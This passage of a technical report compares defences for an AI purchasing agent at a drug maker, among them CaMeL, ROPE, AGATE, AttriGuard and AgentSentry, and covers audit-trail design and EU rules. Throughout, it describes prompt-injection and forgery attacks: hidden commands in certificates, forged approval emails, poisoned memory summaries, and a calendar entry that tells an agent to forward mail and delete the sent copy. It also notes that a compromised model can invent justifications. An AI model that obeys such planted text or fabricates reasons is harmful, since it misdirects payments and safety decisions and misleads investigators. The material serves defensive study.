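A lot whose claimed figure matches the measured one now passes. In attack C, the claimed 99.2 doesn't match the measured 91.0, so the plan stops. In attack A, a hidden command can at most change the claimed figure, and the mismatch again stops the plan. For attack B, the company would write a similar step that checks the quality system for a signed approval without using the email.

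The supplier still has some influence, because a wrong figure on the certificate stops the plan. Strictly speaking, the new label therefore hides an implicit flow. The company can tolerate this because the supplier can now cause only a delay, not an acceptance.

A "verified" label is only as reliable as the check behind it. If the company tests one lot in ten and otherwise relies on the supplier's record, a false figure will usually get a verified label. The label should therefore record which check was done, so that the policy for a critical ingredient can require a test. The label should also apply to only one decision, since a verified assay does not justify changing a payee.

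Software can check that a plan includes the verification step before the plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues built such a checker for CaMeL's plans. It converts the program into a map of every path execution could take, then checks that map against rules written in temporal logic, which describes the order of events. In their example, an agent may disconnect a computer from the network only with the incident team's approval. The drug maker's rule would be that no path reaches the acceptance tool without passing through verification. If a path breaks this rule, the checker returns the plan to the planning model, which can repair it before any tool runs.

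A person can also change a label. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) added this option to FIDES in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Suppose an email lists ten tasks. If the agent reads it as untrusted, the user has to approve ten actions, but if the user endorses the email first, one approval covers them all. On AgentDojo, endorsement and better planning cut human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with earlier designs.

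Endorsing a whole file saves work but gives the document a lot of authority. A clerk who endorses the certificate in attack A also marks the hidden command as trusted, without seeing it. Endorsing a single extracted value would be safer.

### How whole agents handled forged metadata

Choi and colleagues, whose tests of forged metadata on individual models appear above, also compared defences on complete agents. They ran GPT-5.2 on 96 AgentDojo tasks and added 108 attacks that forged details such as a sender's name. The table gives the share of these attacks that succeeded. Planted instructions succeeded less than 1% of the time against every agent, including the undefended one.

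| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier scans incoming text for planted commands | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model judges whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | One model plans, and separate ones carry out the steps | 40.7% |
| Random codes | Field names carry a code the attacker can't guess | 28.7% |
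| CaMeL without policies | The quarantined model reads outside text, with no checks on labels | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Policies check the labels on inputs | 23.1% |
| Progent | Written policies limit each tool call | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Labels also cover implicit flows | 0% |

The two screening tools did badly for understandable reasons. Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of 935 planted instructions but none of the 108 forgeries, which contain no commands. AlignmentCheck looks for actions that depart from the user's request, and an agent that pays the wrong person after being asked to make a payment hasn't obviously departed from it. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 of the forgeries for human review but gave the right reason for only one.

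Normal CaMeL's result reflects the software more than the design. The gap between 25.0% and 23.1% is only two of the 108 attacks, so the labels and policies added almost nothing. Choi and colleagues found that this was because the program dropped a value's label when the quarantined model extracted the value from a tool's output. The policies then treated the value as trusted. They reported this to CaMeL's developers as a bug. A corrected version would presumably do better, but the study doesn't show how much better or with what trade-offs.

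Strict CaMeL blocked every attack, but its utility was 36.5%, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent, so it lost more than half of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. Progent kept utility at 81.4% and random codes kept it at 83.3%, but they let through between a fifth and a third of the attacks. None of these results is good enough for a purchasing agent that runs unattended.

Kolluri and colleagues point out that such comparisons are a little unfair to strict designs, because a blocked action counts as a failed task even though a real company would often ask a person to approve it. The undefended agent also gets credit for acting alone where no sensible company would let it. The objection is fair, but a drug maker that has to approve half of the agent's work may doubt that the agent was worth buying.

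### Separate rules for separate inputs

Strict tracking gives every source the same authority for every decision. Several designs from 2026 instead set rules for individual inputs, as in the table of sources at the start of this section.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, list every tool input through which an attacker could do harm, such as the payee, and give each a default rule. Before a task starts, a model called the router reads the user's request, but no outside documents, and adjusts the rules to fit. A rule can require a value to come from the request itself, from an authenticated source that the request names, or from the user's own protected records. When the agent calls a tool f with inputs x, ordinary code allows the call only if

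x_p ∈ Adm(π(f, p)) for every sensitive input p

Here π(f, p) is the rule for that input, and Adm is the set of values the rule admits at that moment. The code searches the permitted sources for the exact value, so no model has to judge whether a text looks malicious. For payments, the drug maker could require the account number to appear in its supplier register. At worst, an attacker could then redirect a payment to another supplier on the register.

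ROPE takes a sender's identity from the mail service, so it would attribute the forged approval in attack B to the salesperson. However, it wouldn't protect the acceptance decision unless the tool required an approval number as an input. In the program above, the acceptance tool's only input is the lot number, which the user supplied, so ROPE would allow the call regardless of what was in the certificate.

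The rules also block some legitimate tasks. In one test, the user asked the agent to collect an electricity bill from a website and pay it according to the instructions on the bill. The account number appeared only on the bill, which anyone with access to the site could have altered, so ROPE blocked the payment. Denials of this kind accounted for 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE blocked something. Blocking a first payment to an unknown account seems right, and the company can fix the problem permanently by adding the payee to its register.

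Fifty-one attacks still succeeded across all the static tests. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, which ROPE missed because it checks only tool calls. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, for instance a phishing link to the colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the request left a sensitive value entirely to a document the attacker could write.

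Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, compare two graphs. A planning model that has read only the user's request and the list of tools draws up the authorization graph, which sets out the expected steps and where each important input should come from. Another model builds a graph of what the agent did. A checker then looks for differences. In their example, a hotel listing contains a fake flight code, and the agent tries to book a flight with it. The authorization graph requires flight codes to come from the flight search. The fake code doesn't appear there, so the checker blocks the booking.

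With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, this defence, AuthGraph, reduced attack success from 40% to 1%, while utility fell only from 79% to 76%. Its weakness for the drug maker is that it identifies sources by tool. A real approval and a forged one both come from the email tool, so a rule that approvals must come from email would admit attack B. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the check passes if someone has corrupted the flight search itself, which is attack C in another setting. When an exact match fails, the checker can fall back on a language model's judgement, so enforcement isn't purely rule-based.

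*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checks permission and data origin independently. Permission for an action must come from the operator's settings or from an approval that the harness itself recorded. Each approval covers one exact tool call in one session, expires, and allows a limited number of uses. An approval to pay $48,000 to account B therefore doesn't permit a payment to account C. An email that claims approval can't create permission, however convincing it is. Of these designs, AGATE fits the acceptance decision best, because the drug maker could require a recorded approval for the lot.

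AGATE's second check tracks data by matching fragments of what the agent has read against what it is about to send. This method can both miss leaks and block harmless work. In one of the researchers' deployments, a rewritten value got past the check, and the system blocked something in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. The check has trouble telling a leak from ordinary office work such as copying text from one file to another.

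### A learned judgement instead of rules

PROVISO starts from the same distinction between K and G but doesn't enforce it as a rule. Yan and colleagues train a small network on examples of actions and their outcomes. The network receives the trusted material, the external material, the proposed action and an alternative, each marked with its role, so the same sentence looks different to it depending on whether it came from the user or a document. It estimates the value of each action, and the system carries out the one with the higher score after an adjustment:

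a* = argmax_a [V(a) − τ_a]

V is the estimated value of an action, and τ is an offset that sets the balance between caution and usefulness. The developers choose τ on development data, which they keep separate from the test data. When the alternative is to refuse, the rule amounts to blocking an action if its estimated probability of being unsafe exceeds a threshold.

PROVISO has the advantage of comparing the proposed action with an alternative. If the agent proposes to pay account C, ROPE or AGATE can only block the payment, and the invoice stays unpaid unless the agent tries again. PROVISO can select a payment to account B instead, provided the system has prepared that option. A learned judgement might also handle cases that no written rule covers.

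PROVISO's results are promising but hard to apply here. The largest reported gains, 13.84 and 7.07 points in F1 (a score that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms), were in detecting malicious add-ons and unsafe tool calls. Neither task tests for forged documents. On the prompt injection task, Yan and colleagues report that no other defence beat PROVISO on both security and utility, so another defence could still be safer but less useful. The network also needs training examples for each deployment, and a drug maker has few recorded attacks to train it on.

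A rule is clearly better than learned judgement for choosing the payee. The drug maker knows in advance where account numbers may come from, an inspector can read the rule, and a threshold that is right 99% of the time would still misdirect some payments. Learned judgement makes more sense for inputs that rules handle badly, such as the wording of an email, where ROPE allows anything by default.

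### Labels that disappear in memory

All of these designs require labels to stay attached to data until the agent acts. *CONTINUITY* (2026) warns that one component may approve an exact action after another has discarded the information about where the action's data came from. The bug in CaMeL lost a label within a single task, but agents that keep summaries of past work can lose labels even without a bug.

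*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a web page contains an instruction to resume a certain workflow whenever the agent sets up a monitor. When the agent later condenses its notes, the model writing the summary records this as the user's own workflow, so in the next task the instruction appears to be the user's habit. Because nothing in the summary looks like an attack, a filter has little to detect. At the drug maker, a supplier's email in March announcing a new bank account could appear in the agent's notes by June as "we pay this supplier at the new account".

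Their remedy is a rule that a summary may not raise the authority of its sources:

authority(claim) ≤ min(authority of each source that supports the claim)

One design applies something close to Biba's low-water mark to stored notes. The memory software records each memory's source in separate fields that the summarising model can't edit. Before a tool runs, a gate looks up the memories that support the action. Memories from outside sources can support actions that only read data, but an action that spends money, changes credentials or has other external effects needs confirmation from the user. Text in a memory such as "the user confirmed this" doesn't count as confirmation.

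Without protection, summaries written by the open model Qwen2.5-14B led to the unauthorised action in 93.3% of synthetic test cases. A content filter cut this to 20.0%, but made no difference on a second set with better-disguised instructions. With the gate, no unauthorised high-risk action went through. The test's design more or less guarantees that result, because the gate checks for a recorded confirmation, which the legitimate cases had and the malicious ones lacked. The experiment shows convincingly that summaries lose labels and that text filters don't make up for the loss. It doesn't show whether a real product can keep its records of sources and confirmations accurate over months.

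### Which designs faced attackers who adapt

ROPE has the most informative test against attackers who adapt. Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo, a program that rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds, keeping the versions that work best against the defence in use. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, AutoDojo had a negligible effect on ROPE. DRIFT, which checks the agent's actions against a plan made from the user's request, did worse: the attack success rate rose from 7.1% to 28.5% on one model. The rate against Progent exceeded 12% on two models.

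ROPE achieved this result because the code that checks an account number ignores the document's wording. Rewording can therefore change what the agent attempts but not which account numbers the code admits. Ma and colleagues prove this, assuming that the platform's records of who wrote what are correct. ROPE also stopped every attack in a test that spread the attacker's goal over several steps. Those attacks had succeeded up to 71% of the time against undefended agents. Six rounds is a short search, though, and a more patient attacker would probably concentrate on the inputs that ROPE does not restrict.

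This kind of security moderately reduced task completion. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent. CaMeL completed none, so the researchers left it out of the adaptive test. ROPE also depends on a capable router. When the researchers replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with cheaper models, attack success under the standard attack rose from 0.3% to between 1.6% and 5.8%, because those models relaxed too many rules. Forbidding the router to relax any default reduced attack success to zero but roughly halved utility compared with the original setup.

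The evidence for the other designs is weaker. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with one fixed attack, and Choi and colleagues used a fixed set of 108 forgeries. Wang and colleagues report AuthGraph's main results on the attacks supplied with AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Xu and colleagues call one of their test sets adaptive, but it consists of disguises prepared in advance, and they tested every defence on the same memories. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows AGATE's policy and adapts to it, but say their experiments don't prove that its verdicts remain correct however an attack is split or rewritten.

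An adaptive test matters most for PROVISO, because an attacker who can query a learned score can search for inputs that raise it. Against CaMeL and FIDES, an attacker gains less from rewording an input than from finding a value that the policy allows or data whose label the software has lost. The attacks in Choi and colleagues' comparison got past normal CaMeL this way without being adapted to it.

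## Audit trails: reconstructing and reviewing what the agent read

Some attacks will get past every control described so far. When a bad lot turns up in stock, the drug maker has to work out what the agent read, what it did, and which other decisions may be wrong for the same reason. Regulated companies do this with an audit trail, an automatic computer record of who created, changed or deleted data, and when.

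### What regulators expect

The American rule, 21 CFR 11.10(e) (eCFR, *Controls for closed systems*), requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record operators' entries and actions. Changes must not obscure previously recorded information. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record it concerns and let the FDA review and copy it.

The current Annex 11, from 2011, is looser. Under it, companies should consider building in an audit trail based on a risk assessment, document the reason for any change or deletion, and review the trail regularly. The European Commission's draft of July 2025 is much stricter. Under the draft, if an analyst changed an assay result from 91.0 to 99.2 in a laboratory system, the system would record her name and role, both figures, and the date and time, and would prompt her for a reason. No user could edit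 the entry. Only an administrator with no part in manufacturing work could switch the trail off or change the system clock, and doing either would create an entry. A colleague not directly involved in the work would review the trail, normally before the batch was released.

These clauses are about people changing data. The draft calls for a log of "all manual user interactions", which arguably leaves out an agent's tool calls. The clauses also don't require a log of what someone read before acting. That is tolerable with a human operator, because an investigator can ask her what she read. In attack B, an ordinary audit trail would show that the purchasing agent accepted lot 4471 at 9:02, but it wouldn't lead an investigator to the salesperson's email.

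### A log entry for the purchasing agent

An agent's log therefore has to record its inputs as well as its actions. The entry below is for attack B, in a version of the agent that can accept lots without a signed approval. The hashes are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 20817; 12 October 2026, 09:02:14 UTC |
| Request | "Check the paperwork for lot 4471", from the purchasing clerk's account |
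| Model and prompt | Exact model version and settings; developer's instructions, version 12, hash 5e1c… |
| Documents | Certificate for lot 4471, hash 9f3a…, fetched 09:01:50; email 14, hash c27b…, fetched 09:01:58; ingredient specification, version 4, hash 08d6… |
| Text placed in the context | Full text saved, hash 41d0…; includes the lines in email 14 recording the quality manager's approval |
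| Provenance labels | Certificate: supplier, signature valid. Email 14, entire body: salesperson's address, DMARC pass. Specification: company register |
| Tool call | Accept lot 4471 |
| Old and new value | Lot status: "quarantined" changed to "accepted" |
| Model's stated reason | "Assay is below the limit, but the quality manager has approved the lot" |
| Approval | None in the quality system; no person asked |
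| Previous hash; this entry's hash | b7e2…; 63fa… |

An investigator could spot the forgery in a few minutes. The model's stated reason is an approval that isn't in the quality system, and the text claiming that approval came from the salesperson's address. All of this information was available before the agent accepted the lot, so a harness that can record it in this entry could also have used it to block the call.

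The harness has to save the exact text the model received, because the original file may not show it. In attack A, an investigator who opened the certificate would see an ordinary table, while the saved text would contain the hidden command. If the agent used retrieval, the log should also show which passages it got, since it may have seen only three paragraphs of a 40-page document.

A version number can also be correct but unhelpful. Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate* (CAPA is corrective and preventive action, the industry's procedure for fixing the cause of a failure) describes an agent that checks a batch record against a current, approved specification for the wrong strength of the product, so a result outside the correct limit passes. To show this mistake, the log would have to include the product and strength each document covers.

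When a person approves an action, the log should record what that person saw. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to explain failures in work that people and AI share, because many of these failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, a clerk might approve an action after reading a prompt that repeats the model's mistake about who sent an email. A log that records only the approval would not show that the clerk was misinformed.

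### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The harness should write the log, and the agent should have no tool that can change it. Otherwise, a hidden command could include an instruction to keep itself out of the record. The model's own explanation can't replace the log. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a compromised model can invent a justification for a malicious action afterwards. In attack B, the explanation would be wrong even if the model invented nothing, because the model has mistaken the salesperson's words for the quality manager's. The sample entry therefore includes the model's reason only as output to compare with the other fields.

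People can tamper with logs too. Many companies' software only adds rows to the audit table, but a database administrator, or anyone who steals the administrator's password, can edit the table directly. Buta, in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, recommends exposing such edits with a hash chain, in which each hash also covers the one before it. Rajagopalan and Rao protect an agent's history the same way.

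Suppose an intruder changes the sender in entry 20817 from the salesperson to the quality manager. When a checking program recomputes the entry's hash, the result no longer matches the stored hash. If the intruder replaces the stored hash as well, entry 20818 fails the check because it still contains the old hash. The intruder would have to recompute the hash of every later entry to hide the change.

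Someone with full control of the database can do that quickly. Buta's claim that a chain lets a company "mathematically prove" that nobody has modified the entries therefore holds only if the latest hash is stored somewhere the intruder can't reach. Buta writes that a company can do this by signing the latest hash every day with a key kept offline, or by registering it with an outside timestamp service. With daily signing, an intruder could still rewrite the entries made since the last signature.

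The harness must also add entries one at a time, because two entries that both follow 20817 would break the chain. Buta advises companies to mark entries that predate the chain as unprotected. Adding hashes to them later wouldn't show that they were unaltered, since whoever added the hashes could have changed the entries first. Buta acknowledges that Part 11 doesn't explicitly require a hash chain, but an inspector may well ask how the company would know if someone had altered its audit trail.

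### Which passage caused the action

The log shows that a passage was in the agent's context, but not whether it affected what the agent did. In the case of lot 4471, the forged approval is an obvious possible cause. But if the agent had read 30 emails before making a payment, the investigator might not be able to tell which one influenced it.

One test is to rerun the step without the suspect passage and see whether the action changes:

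effect = P(action | full context) − P(action | context without the passage)

If the agent accepts the lot in 19 of 20 reruns with the forged approval and in 1 of 20 without it, the estimated effect is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. This measures how much the decision depends on the removed text, but not whether that text is malicious, since removing the amount from an honest invoice would also prevent the payment. The test can also miss a real cause. If two emails each contain a forged approval, removing only one may not change the decision.

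AttriGuard applies a version of this test while the agent runs. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, the system reruns that step with the same history of actions but rewrites the outside text to weaken any commands. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and commands into neutral statements, so an order to send a report becomes a statement that, according to the document, someone should send it. If the agent no longer proposes the call, or proposes it with different inputs that a second model judges inconsistent with the user's task, the system blocks it. Otherwise, the agent continues with the original text, because the rewriting removes useful detail.

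*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead removes the suspect text. After a tool returns a document, the system replaces the user's request with a question about whether the document contains text meant to control the agent, and has the model quote any such passages. It then restores the user's request, deletes the quoted passages, and reruns the step without executing any tools. If the agent no longer proposes the same action, the system treats the deleted text as a likely cause. It also looks for a gradual shift in control over three successive steps. When it detects an attack, it lets the agent continue from the cleaned text. In one set of tests, the agent completed 92% of attacked tasks this way, compared with 55% when the system stopped at each alarm.

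One of their examples shows how the method can trace a delayed attack. A user asks for help scheduling a lunch, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to read the user's unread email, forward it to the attacker and delete the sent message. The agent first looks up a contact and creates the event, and it would still take both actions if the planted text were removed. It would not take its third action, reading the email. The system can therefore link the third action to text that entered the context before the first.

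| | AttriGuard | AgentSentry |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo | 0% on four models | 0 of 949 on each of three models |
| Attacks designed to beat the defence | 4 of 61 and 6 of 61, on two models | 2 of 19 |
| Time per task | About 3 times as long | 1.9 times as long under attack, 2.2 times without |
| Tokens used | About twice as many | 2.0 times as many under attack, 2.5 times without |

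The results for adaptive attacks are not comparable. He et al. gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each case, and on one model, raising the limit to 500 made no difference. The AgentSentry test used the 19 of 36 prepared attack variations that worked on an undefended agent. Both teams used older models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested AttriGuard and got worse results than its developers had. Between 1.5% and 7.3% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and AttriGuard interfered with 21% to 26% of harmless tasks, compared with 2% to 5% for AgentSentry. Zhang and colleagues may not have got the best performance from a rival's system, but the false alarms are a reasonable concern for an agent that runs all day. In longer tasks, where the planted text had to persist through up to 24 documents or other items, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry and 71 against AttriGuard.

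The attacks that succeeded are the most informative part of both studies for the drug maker. Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to get the agent to visit a website, and the attacker had reduced the text to a hint that more information was available there. The text contained no command, so there was little to weaken. Both successful attacks on AgentSentry presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. A forged approval and a false assay work in much the same way, so these systems would probably stop attack A but let attacks B and C through. He et al. left out cases where the user had let a document fully determine the harmful action, and they acknowledge that tracing causes can't verify such a document's content.

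An investigator has an advantage over both systems because she can remove any passage, whether or not it looks like a command. She could delete the forged approval from the saved text of entry 20817 and rerun the decision 20 times. She would need to do this only for disputed decisions, so the cost would matter much less. Neither team tested this use. Rerunning a decision also requires access to the same model, which the provider may have withdrawn by then. Even with the same model, He et al. saw occasional differences between runs after fixing every setting they could. They think the main cause is that providers send requests to different versions of their systems.

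### Finding affected decisions, and deterring attackers

A good log is most useful once the company knows a source was bad. Suppose it learns in December that a supplier has been inventing assay results since March. It can search the log for every decision that used one of the supplier's certificates, find the lots, and quarantine whatever it still has. Without the log, it would have to recheck everything the agent had accepted, or guess. The draft Annex 11 requires trails that people can search and sort, and rejects "flat and locked files". The search will miss a decision that relied on an unlabelled summary of a certificate, so the agent's notes need source labels too.

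An audit trail helps most when the action can still be reversed. If the company finds the forged approval while lot 4471 is still in the warehouse, it has lost only some time. If patients have taken the medicine, it can recall the remaining packs but can't undo the harm. A payment to a criminal's account may be gone within minutes. Controls on irreversible actions therefore have to work before the tool runs.

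Logs also deter some people. Part 11 requires companies to hold individuals accountable for what they do under their electronic signatures, "in order to deter record and signature falsification". This makes sense for employees, who can be identified and disciplined. It also somewhat deters the salesperson in attack B, whose employer could lose a customer if the drug maker traced the email. It hardly deters someone who plants text on a web page from an anonymous account, or who uses a stolen password and leaves a trail leading to the wrong person.

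### How much to review, and how often

One person cannot review every entry in such a log. An agent that handles 150 documents a day and takes ten steps on each produces 1,500 entries a day, which would take 25 hours to review at one minute each. The draft Annex 11 says that reviewing every entry "may not be effective" and calls for companies to target reviews by risk, with particular attention to the reasons for changes.

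For the purchasing agent, ordinary code could select the entries that need human review. It might flag any acceptance justified by an approval that isn't in the quality system, any payment to a new account, and any document whose visible page differs from its extracted text. Reviewing 30 flagged entries a day at five minutes each would take two and a half hours. A small random sample of the rest would show whether the code misses entries that need review. Using a language model as the reviewer is riskier, because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the reviewing model.

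The timing of a review should depend on the consequences of finding a problem late. Under the draft, companies should review trails before releasing a batch, unless they can justify the risk of finding a problem later. That works for lot acceptance, because days or weeks may pass before the ingredient becomes a finished medicine, but payments need a check before the money leaves. The chain check needs no human time and can run every night.

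Some errors show up only when many entries are reviewed together. Pharmaceutical Online describes a drug company's AI tool that proposed risk ratings for manufacturing incidents. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. A periodic review found that incidents from one site were always rated low or medium, though some should have been rated high. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, so it was looking for words such as "sterile" that rarely appeared in incidents from this site, which did packaging. The drug maker could look for similar patterns every month, such as a supplier whose lots the agent never rejects.

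### Privacy of the stored text

A log of everything the agent read is a copy of a large part of the company's correspondence. It will include bank details, suppliers' prices, and perhaps a colleague's email explaining an absence by describing an illness. Deleting that email from the mailbox doesn't delete it from the log, and anyone who breaks into the log gets all of this information in one place.

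An audit trail that nobody can edit conflicts with legal duties to erase personal data. The company can reduce the conflict by putting only the hash of each text in the chain and storing the text separately, encrypted with its own key. When the company no longer has grounds to keep a text, it destroys the key, and the chain still passes its checks. An investigator can then no longer read the passage or rerun the decision, so the company has to choose different retention periods for different material. For example, it might keep a certificate for as long as the batch record but delete unrelated emails much sooner. The hash should also cover a random value stored with the encrypted text, since otherwise someone could confirm a guess about a short message by hashing it. Better still, the harness can withhold emails the agent doesn't need.

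### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Providers, the companies that supply such systems, must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* lists a six-month minimum for companies that use the systems as well. Keeping logs for only six months could be too short for a medicine that stays on the market for years.

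These duties don't apply yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026 to a regulation postponing the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems may never apply to the purchasing agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by certain EU laws, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas. An agent that screens CVs would generally qualify because recruitment is a listed area. One that checks certificates and pays invoices probably wouldn't, however much damage a wrong decision could do. The drug maker's duty to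 keep an audit trail would then come mainly from the manufacturing rules.
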